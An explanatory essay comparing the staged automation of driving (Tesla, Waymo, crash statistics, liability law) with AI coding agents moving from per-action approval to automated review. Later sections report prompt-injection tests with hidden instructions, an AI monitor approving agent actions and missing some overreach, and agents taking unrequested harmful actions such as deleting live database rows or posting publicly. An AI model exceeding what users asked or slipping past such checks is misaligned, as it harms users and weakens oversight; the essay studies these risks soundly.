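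Companies settle for many reasons, so these agreements aren't evidence that Tesla was at fault. Their terms are usually secret, and evidence that would have come out at trial often stays private too, so other carmakers and regulators learn little from them.

### When Autopilot lets go

In June 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. Some critics concluded that Tesla had designed the system to switch off so that the company could blame the driver.

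The finding does not show that, because NHTSA did not report why each shutdown happened. Driver assistance may switch off because the driver brakes or steers, emergency braking takes over, or the software can no longer find a safe path, and all of these tend to happen just before a crash. Switching off late would also do little to keep a crash out of the statistics, since Tesla says it counts any crash in which Autopilot was on within the five seconds before impact, and NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds.

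The finding does show that these drivers got no useful handover. Where NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible for eight seconds on average. That gave an attentive driver time to react, but not someone relying on the car to signal a problem. On Card Sound Road, McGee's car covered about 46 metres in the 1.65 seconds after Autopilot switched off. Even a driver who braked hard immediately would need about 50 metres to stop from 62 mph.

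A statement such as "Autopilot was off at the moment of impact" can be accurate and still mislead a court. To decide who was driving, a jury needs to know what the system was doing in the half-minute before the crash and what the driver could see.

### What a name promises

A feature's name can affect responsibility by changing what drivers expect. NHTSA has objected to the name "Autopilot". In the fire engine case, Judge Vince Chhabria called the name misleading in a 2025 ruling that allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed.

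There is little direct evidence of how many people the name misleads. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That is a small minority, but a dangerous one if those people buy the car. McGee knew the car was not self-driving, and there was no evidence that he had heard Elon Musk's claims about it, though he had probably watched videos of people driving hands-free.

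California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in July 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding against the company. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave Tesla time to correct its marketing first. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licences.

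Customers have found it harder to sue as a group. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California owners pursue class claims over Tesla's statements about self-driving, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). A ruling on class claims does not decide whether the statements were true, but few owners would pay for their own lawsuit over the price of a software package.

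Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after objections from Germany. A clearer name should help new buyers, but people who have used the system for months will probably judge it more by how it drives than by its name.

### Rules that move responsibility with authority

Mercedes-Benz has said it will take responsibility for crashes caused by a fault in Drive Pilot while the system is driving, as long as the driver uses the system as instructed and takes over when asked.

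The promise is narrower than it may sound, because in Germany the car's registered keeper remains liable to victims regardless of fault. The keeper's insurer therefore normally pays first and can then try to recover the money from Mercedes. Germany changed its road traffic law in 2017 to let drivers of such cars look away from the road, as long as they stay ready to take over. The main benefit to the driver is that looking away, as the system allows, is no longer negligent in itself.

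Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. A company, often the manufacturer, must be responsible for how each authorised car drives. Regulators can fine that company or withdraw the authorisation.

The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person can't be prosecuted for how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but is still responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victims when a self-driving car causes a crash, and can then claim against whoever was at fault.

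A moral crumple zone is most likely to reappear at the handover. The car can signal the user-in-charge to take control, and their immunity ends when the time allowed for the transition runs out. If that time is too short, or the signal is easy to miss, the user could become responsible for a situation they do not yet understand. The Act requires the car to give enough time, but regulators will have to decide how much is enough for someone who was watching a film.

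The UK government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested it yet. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in ways likely to make people think it can drive itself when the government has not authorised it to do so. This marketing rule covers partially automated cars, even though the Act's transfer of responsibility does not apply to them.

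## Did the step-by-step route make driving safer?

Courts decide who was to blame for a particular crash, but judging whether supervised automation has made driving safer requires comparing how often cars crash per mile with the system on to how often they would have crashed over the same miles without it. Nobody can observe the second rate, so every study estimates it from other trips, drivers or cars.

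### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla has published crash figures since 2018. The table combines US rates from IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), published in July, with two older baselines from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). "Active safety" means features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
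|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 5.5 million | 1.6 million |
| Tesla driven by hand, with active safety | 2.2 million | 717,000 |
| Tesla driven by hand, without active safety | 855,000 | Not given |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | Not given |

On these figures, a Tesla using the system has 60% fewer major collisions per mile than one driven by hand with active safety, and 88% fewer than the average American car.

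The comparison with the average car is the weaker one. Tesla counts a collision of its own cars as major if an airbag or similar device fired, but its national figure counts crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Two US senators objected in a letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), that the towing measure includes many milder crashes and that federal data on airbag crashes were available. They also noted that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla. The table supports this point, since a newer Tesla driven by hand already goes more than three times as far between major collisions as the average car.

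Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct. It avoids both problems, but the two groups of miles it compares still differ.

### How road mix changes a crash rate

Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads because they have no junctions, cyclists or oncoming traffic. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports that drivers in North America in 2025 covered 63% of their Full Self-Driving miles on motorways, compared with 46% of the miles they drove by hand.

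Suppose the system has no effect on safety at all. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, quotes Tesla's baselines as one major collision every 1.5 million miles on motorways and one every 505,000 miles elsewhere. Applying those rates to 100 million miles of each kind of driving gives:

| Driving | Motorway share | Motorway crashes | Other crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 46% | 31 | 107 | 138 |
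| Full Self-Driving | 63% | 42 | 73 | 115 |
| A system used almost only on motorways | 95% | 63 | 10 | 73 |

Full Self-Driving appears to prevent 16% of crashes, although it prevents none. The share in the third row is invented, but Tesla intended the early Autopilot for motorways, and such a system would seem to cut crashes by 47%.

However, differences in the types of road driven explain only a small part of the safety advantage Tesla currently claims. On each type of road, Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system than when people drive manually with active safety features on.

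The mix of roads can also make a system look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, notes that the share of Full Self-Driving miles away from motorways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the baseline rates above, that change alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 7%. Some of the deterioration the newsletter describes may therefore come from a change in where people drive.

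### What the road type leaves out

Tesla says its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it warns against reading the results as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Drivers choose when to use the system, and many of the owners Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed switched it off before situations they expected it to handle badly. Those difficult miles then count as manual driving.

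Tesla's five-second rule for attributing crashes to the system causes a similar problem. If the car makes a mistake and the driver takes over eight seconds before the crash, the crash counts as manual driving. Probably few crashes unfold that slowly, but each one that does is added to the human total instead of the system's.

The cars may differ too. Tesla limits its Full Self-Driving figures to cars with its newest widely sold computer. The figures for manual driving cover about 25 billion miles, most of what its American fleet drives in a year, so they must include many older cars.

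Tesla also misses many crashes that don't set off an airbag, as NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation. Even a severe crash can go unrecorded if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. Crashes in manual driving go unrecorded for the same reasons, so these gaps don't necessarily bias the comparison. They would make the system look safer than it is if crashes with it on were more likely to break the antenna, which is possible when neither the car nor the driver brakes.

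Tesla's lane-change figures come closest to testing the effect of removing the driver's approval. The company reports 99% fewer minor collisions during motorway lane changes with the system than by hand. But it doesn't compare changes the driver approved with changes the car made by itself, which is the comparison needed to test a confirmation prompt. In 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, the car had warned the driver to pay attention within the previous seven seconds. Tesla regards that share as evidence that drivers are attentive, but it amounts to about 13 million lane changes. Tesla also asked European regulators to let the car start manoeuvres regardless of such warnings.

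Small samples also produce large safety multiples. IT之家 reports Tesla's claim that the system is 8.5 times safer than driving by hand on European motorways, based on 41.9 million kilometres without a major collision. Calculating a ratio from zero collisions requires an assumption about the next one. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could be as high as about three major collisions over that distance.

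Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting crashes without accounting for miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was a record, but Full Self-Driving mileage had also grown, from 670 million miles in 2023 to 4.25 billion in 2025 (Teslarati, 2026).

### Separating steering from emergency braking

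Cars with partial automation usually have automatic emergency braking too, which is known to prevent crashes. Researchers therefore need to compare cars that have both with cars that have only emergency braking. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, has done this with insurance claims.

HLDI (2019) found early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, though it could not explain how. By 2021 it had examined more data on Nissan Rogues and on BMWs and Minis. For the BMW group, eDriving reports that collision warning and emergency braking together were associated with 7% fewer collision claims and 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer property damage claims. Neither BMW's automated steering nor Nissan's ProPILOT Assist brought a further statistically significant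 reduction.

One advantage of counting every claim over Tesla's method is that a driver can't improve the result by switching the system off before a difficult junction. But CleanTechnica (2024) points out that the claims don't show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Many low-speed bumps in towns could hide a benefit on motorways.

*Convenience or safety system?* (2024), by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile in 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. It used police reports because they record the road where each crash happened. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with lane-departure prevention alone.

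The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on motorways, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely use the system. Something else about those cars or their owners may explain both results.

Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the evidence suggests that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). That description is consistent with the results for the cars studied, but failing to find a benefit doesn't prove there is none. These cars also had early systems that could do far less than current software, so we can't tell from these results whether Full Self-Driving prevents crashes. There seems to be no independent study of Full Self-Driving of comparable quality.

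### Google tried supervision first

Google considered selling a supervised system before Tesla did. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), from Google's self-driving project (now Waymo), describes a trial that began in autumn 2012. Employees from outside the project commuted in Lexus cars. They drove onto the motorway themselves, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had signed a promise to watch the road at all times, and they knew that cameras were filming them.

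Volunteers who tested Google's automated driving feature liked it. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. Another volunteer turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. In 2013 an employee fell asleep at about 55 mph, and Google ended the project, which it had called AutoPilot, according to Business Insider. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness" (Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*).

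Google published its account in October 2015, the month Tesla released Autosteer. It cited a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. At 65 mph a car travels almost 500 metres in that time.

The trial is weak evidence about how often drivers stop watching, because Google released anecdotes but no rates. Google also had a commercial reason to prefer full automation, which could carry people who can't drive. But the trial is good evidence against relying on instructions, since these volunteers had agreed to the rules in writing and broke them on camera. It doesn't show whether a system that checked drivers' eyes and locked out inattentive drivers would have worked.

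### Waymo added places

Waymo used trained staff, not customers, as human supervisors during testing. It then removed the person from the driver's seat in one limited area at a time. The table combines yearly mileage from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) with Waymo's totals.

| Area | First year of public service | Driverless miles that year | Driverless miles in 2024 | Total by June 2026 |
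|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 74,000 | 20.9 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 70,000 | 13.5 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 140,000 | 5.0 million | 67.1 million |

With Austin and Atlanta, the total is 271.3 million miles. Like Tesla, Waymo expanded gradually and changed its software along the way. But Tesla expanded the task that the car performs while a customer supervises, whereas Waymo expanded the area where the car does all the driving with no supervisor on board. Waymo remained responsible for the driving throughout.

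People still help when a car can't interpret something. The car can request information from a remote employee whom the company has hired and trained, whereas Tesla relies on whoever bought the car to supervise it.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human crashes in the same places, at the same times of day and on the same days of the week. The last column gives the range of results reasonably consistent with the data.

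| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 77% to 88% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% fewer | 80% to 93% fewer |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% fewer | 78% to 100% fewer |

The adjustment for time and place helps Waymo, whose cars drive a much larger share of their miles late at night and in dense areas than human drivers do. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Even if the largest adjustment were undone, Waymo's cars would still have about 69% fewer injury crashes.

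Waymo's own researchers wrote that paper, so a separate analysis by IIHS matters. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless and test vehicles from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. This method requires judgement, but it avoids counting minor crashes, such as scraped bumpers, against the driverless cars when human drivers rarely report them.

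The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. IIHS did not adjust for time of day, which probably made Waymo's results look worse.

Both studies leave out motorways, where Waymo had driven little without a human driver, and none of the cities gets much snow. Fatal crashes are still too rare for a separate comparison. Crash rates also don't measure other dangerous behaviour, such as driving past stopped school buses.

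The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars doesn't seem to matter much. Waymo cites a study done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021. It is harder to compare Waymo with sober drivers who are watching the road, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

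Waymo's record also does not show that other driverless cars are safe. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that crash-rate studies can cover only operators that publish their mileage. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, did not publish enough data for IIHS to calculate a rate. One of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company's programme later shut down.

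### Can the two records be compared?

The closest thing to a shared safety measure for Waymo and Tesla is how often an airbag fires in the company's own car. Waymo's rate is about once every 20 million miles, all on city streets, while Tesla reports one major collision with Full Self-Driving every 5.5 million miles on all roads. The comparison favours Waymo, especially since city streets are more dangerous per mile. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) found that human drivers in large US urban areas have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways. But Tesla also counts crashes that trigger other devices, such as seat-belt tensioners, and its customers drive on fast rural roads that Waymo doesn't serve. The figures can't isolate the effect of having a human supervisor.

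How Tesla's taxis compare with human drivers depends heavily on how crashes are defined and counted. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, nearly all with an employee on board as a safety monitor, and concluded that the taxis crashed at eight times the human rate. It assumed one human crash every 500,000 miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, or 2.6 times in 800,000 miles. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were worth reporting to the police, as in the IIHS sample, the comparable number is three. The true number is probably higher, because the reporting rules no longer covered many minor incidents by then. The sample is too small to show whether these cars were better or worse than human drivers.

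The supervised route is cheaper and easier to scale. Waymo has to buy, maintain and staff its fleet, while Tesla sends software to cars that customers have already paid for. In 2025 alone, Full Self-Driving covered more than 15 times Waymo's total driverless mileage up to June 2026. At Tesla's rate for manually driven cars with active safety, drivers would have had about 1,930 major collisions over those miles. If the system prevents 60% of them, it prevented about 1,160 that year, which would strongly support the makers' argument that a partial system can save lives before a complete one is ready. If it instead makes driving 10% more dangerous, it caused about 190 additional major collisions.

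Tesla could measure the software's effect on safety by choosing at random which owners get its free trials. It should be able to keep drivers' choices about when to use the system from skewing the result by comparing all major collisions in the two groups, whether or not the system was on. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 300,000 cars in each group for a year, and there are more than three million Teslas in the United States.

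## Are AI agents gaining authority in the same way?

Programmers were the first to hand work to AI agents on a large scale. In about five years, their tools have gone from suggesting lines of code to working unattended overnight. GitHub, a code-hosting company, previewed Copilot in 2021. It suggested the next few lines, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them. Later assistants edited files and ran commands if the programmer agreed. Current agents take a goal, plan the work, change files, run tests and fix what fails.

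These assistants started at step 3 of the lane-change scale, where the software proposes something and a person confirms it. For a while, only the size of the proposals grew. A programmer can read a suggested line at a glance, but an approved command may change dozens of files, and an approved plan may cover an afternoon's work. The UN rules for partial automation similarly let one confirmation cover a series of manoeuvres. The tools reached step 4 when their makers let software approve the proposals.

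### Claude Code stops asking

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-documented case. Anthropic says users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. When it launched in February 2025, it showed a permission prompt before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that it stopped people from starting a large task and walking away. Some developers avoided the prompts with a setting that skipped every check, although Anthropic warned against using it outside isolated environments.

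In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, an option between these two. Another AI model reviews the agent's actions and allows those it classifies as safe. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Five months later, automated approval became the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) said new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, and Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed the change that day. On 22 October, Anthropic said most Claude apps on those plans would make the same change the next week. Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry for this in late October or November, so the change may have come gradually or late.

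| Date | Release | What the user still had to do | Lane-change step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GitHub Copilot preview | Accept or ignore each suggestion | 3 |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Approve each file change and command | 3 |
| March 2026 | Auto mode as an option | Answer when the agent asks; review the work | 4 (3 by default) |
| August 2026 | Auto mode as the default on three plans | The same, unless the user chooses manual approval | 4 |
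| October 2026 | Extension to most Claude apps announced | The same | 4 |

Tesla was more cautious than Anthropic about defaults, since it left the lane-change confirmation on unless an owner turned it off. Anthropic's change affects people who never open the settings, though anyone can switch back.

In another respect, Anthropic was more careful than Tesla. When a Tesla owner turned off the confirmation, only the driver's attention remained as a check on the car's choice. Claude Code replaced the user's approval with a separate software check. But the driver still had to watch the road, whereas auto mode is meant to let the user leave. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three sets of changes ready in the morning.

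The user's formal role has changed much less. In *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, Anthropic announced that it was merging its chatbot and its office agent, and promised users that "You keep the final say". An engineer at the payroll software company Gusto told Vorwerck something similar about auto mode: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

AI agents are also gaining access to more programs and data, much as a car's operating domain expands. In November, Anthropic began letting Claude work in desktop programs on business customers' computers and let American subscribers link their bank accounts so that Claude could answer questions about them. A new version of its projects feature, which lets users hand over a stream of related work, turns on automatically for eligible teams from 9 December unless an owner declines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026)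 announced a preview of an app in which Claude works as a "proactive agent".

Mode confusion is also possible. Claude Code's starting mode depends on the plan, how the developer signs in and what an administrator has set. According to Anthropic's manual, a session that starts in manual mode for one of these reasons displays a notice in the terminal but not in a popular code editor. The more likely mistake in the editor is to expect auto mode when the session is in manual mode, which is harmless because the developer soon sees a prompt. Wrongly expecting manual mode is worse, because a developer who expects to be asked may take the absence of prompts to mean that nothing has happened yet.

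### OpenAI and GitHub took similar routes

When OpenAI's coding agent Codex launched in April 2025, users could approve every edit and command, approve only the commands, or let it do both without approval inside a restricted environment. It now has an Auto-review mode, comparable to Claude Code's auto mode, and a Full Access mode. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) notes that Codex combines its approval modes with fixed rules and a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can reach. A sandbox is rather like Ford's map of approved roads, because its limits apply even when nobody is paying attention.

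*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's first browsing agent, Operator, let users take control of the browser. When its successor, ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, it asked for permission before actions with real consequences, such as purchases, and required the user to watch some sensitive tasks, such as sending email. Asking only about important actions reduces the number of prompts, but the software then has to recognise which actions are important.

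GitHub gave Copilot an agent mode in 2025 that asked before running commands unless the user had approved them in advance. It also released an agent that works unattended on GitHub's servers and delivers its changes as a draft for a person to review. With the second agent, the person approves the finished work instead of each action. This suits code well, because a bad draft does no damage until someone accepts it, but reviewing an email after an agent has sent it can't undo the sending.

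Developers often work under several of these arrangements at once. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 91% used at least two agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they could barely see or control.

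Anthropic paid for the only direct comparison of Codex and Claude Code cited here. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, ran 72 scenarios ten times each. In each scenario, the agent read text containing hidden instructions to do something harmful. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded in Auto-review mode and 19% in Full Access mode. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Even with no automated check, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so the result is better evidence about the models than about automated approval.

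### What 97% approval means

Unlike Tesla with its suggested lane changes, Anthropic has published how often people accept what Claude Code proposes. Users approved 97% of permission prompts.

We can't tell from that figure alone whether the proposals were good or the users approved them carelessly. Most prompts concern routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything Claude proposes. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder.

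Users' settings are better evidence that they were tired of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's terminal users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks skipped. Switching those sessions to auto mode reduces the agent's authority somewhat, so a fair comparison has to include people who had turned the prompts off as well as those who were reading them.

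People don't always think carefully before choosing "don't ask again". Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services. Even among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code would not reveal that the agent had deleted a file or sent out a password while working.

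Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve. Developers who gave agents more freedom also looked less closely when a prompt did appear. These are volunteers' own accounts of their habits, and they can't show which habit causes which.

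### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. It worked as follows:

1. Each tester worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or rejected its actions.
2. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command.
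3. The research company recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.
4. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check.

People stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check stopped 89%. Anthropic's figures for the cases where people and the check disagreed are enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
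|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that, in this study, keeping the prompts and adding the check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone. People caught 5% of the commands that the check missed, so the two did not make up for each other's weaknesses.

People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as the prompts mounted, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue so far, and it resembles the lapses of drivers who supervise a reliable car. However, careless testers may account for part of the drop, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may be overrepresented among the late results.

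The study has important limits. Anthropic designed the comparison and had a commercial interest in the result because it makes the product. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. They knew they were taking part in a study and may have assumed that nothing in it could do harm. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably do better than 13.6%, but it is hard to say by how much.

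Yan's independent experiment suggests that how often people stop an agent depends heavily on the setting. Yan asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 60% of these seven, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands.

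Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts in plain language instead of dozens of technical ones, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they had good reason to stay alert. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, which makes them harder to spot. The overreach in Yan's study was also milder. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time, and some may have welcomed it. They approved an unrequested public post about the trip 21% of the time.

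Yan also tested a version in which an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The model referred all seven cases of overreach, and people then approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Both results are a reason for caution about designs that leave hard cases to a human, who may approve the very actions the software held back for review.

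### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other main comparison uses sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that allow this use of their data. An AI model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

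Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, these are not the rates for ordinary use, and even the ranking could be wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones. Serious harm would then appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions (1% × 6.3%) and 0.072% of all automated ones (3% × 2.4%), so manual approval would have the slightly lower rate. Publishing the real flagging rates would show whether the ranking reverses.

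Users also choose when to approve by hand. The Gusto engineer switches auto mode off for work on live systems, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm. Drivers' choices about when to use driver assistance skew Tesla's crash figures in the same way.

However, a smaller share of auto mode sessions contained serious harm, even though they can run for longer and so have more opportunities to go wrong. Comparing harm per hour of work might favour auto mode more strongly. The best evidence would come from giving randomly chosen users access to auto mode and counting serious harm across all their sessions, whichever mode they used.

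### How many more dangerous commands cancel the gain?

Automated approval can be safer for each command and still lead to more damage if it lets agents attempt many more dangerous commands. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands under manual approval. At the testers' average rate, people would let about 86 through, while the automated check would let through 11. If longer runs in auto mode led the agent to attempt about 780 dangerous commands, roughly eight times as many, the check would also let through about 86 (86 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 782), and the safety gain would disappear.

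The break-even point is the share that people let through divided by the share that the check lets through, so it varies considerably with how well people supervise.

| Supervisor | Dangerous or unrequested actions let through | Break-even multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 8.6 |
| Anthropic's testers on average | 86% | 7.8 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | 83% | 7.5 |
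| Yan's participants, deciding every action | 40% | 3.6 |
| A careful reviewer who stops nine in ten | 10% | 0.9 |

The fourth row is only a rough illustration because it mixes two experiments with different kinds of action. The last row is invented. In it, a very careful reviewer loses a little safety by switching, even if the agent does no extra work. The quality of the check matters just as much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach in an earlier company test, which would lower the break-even for the average tester to about five.

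Anthropic's output figure suggests that dangerous commands would increase by much less than the eightfold break-even point. Among business customers who adopted Claude Code, auto mode users completed about 25% more sets of code changes. If dangerous commands rose by the same 25%, the check would let through about 14 where people had let through 86. Vorwerck also writes that Claude now works "9x longer between interruptions" than under the previous default. That multiple is close to the break-even point, but an agent that does the same hour's work with a ninth of the pauses attempts no more dangerous commands than before.

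Keener developers may adopt auto mode sooner, so the 25% figure isn't a clean measure of its effect. Dangerous commands could also grow faster than output, because a user who no longer approves each step may set more ambitious tasks, start several agents at once or give them access to more systems. Anthropic would learn more by counting the dangerous commands its agents attempt per user per week, before and after the change of default, than by comparing catch rates again.

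Even at the break-even point, the user would have got much more work done for the same amount of damage. Carmakers make a similar argument when they count crashes per mile. This argument is reasonable for small mistakes that users can undo, but a company with one customer database will care more about the total number of chances to lose it.

### Supervising without prompts

Approving actions is only one way to supervise an agent. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the results. People could therefore give up approval prompts and still supervise well.

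Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions from before auto mode existed. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stop.)

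Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something needs correcting. That is plausible, and it resembles how Tesla owners learned which situations the car handled badly. However, a user who sees prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. The reasons people gave for interrupting also had little to do with danger. The most common were that the agent needed missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

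The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turns were growing quickly. The length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The rise didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were choosing to hand over more as they got used to the tool.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. A Level 2 car rarely helps its driver this way. But the agent asks only when it detects uncertainty, so its questions don't protect against mistakes it makes with confidence.

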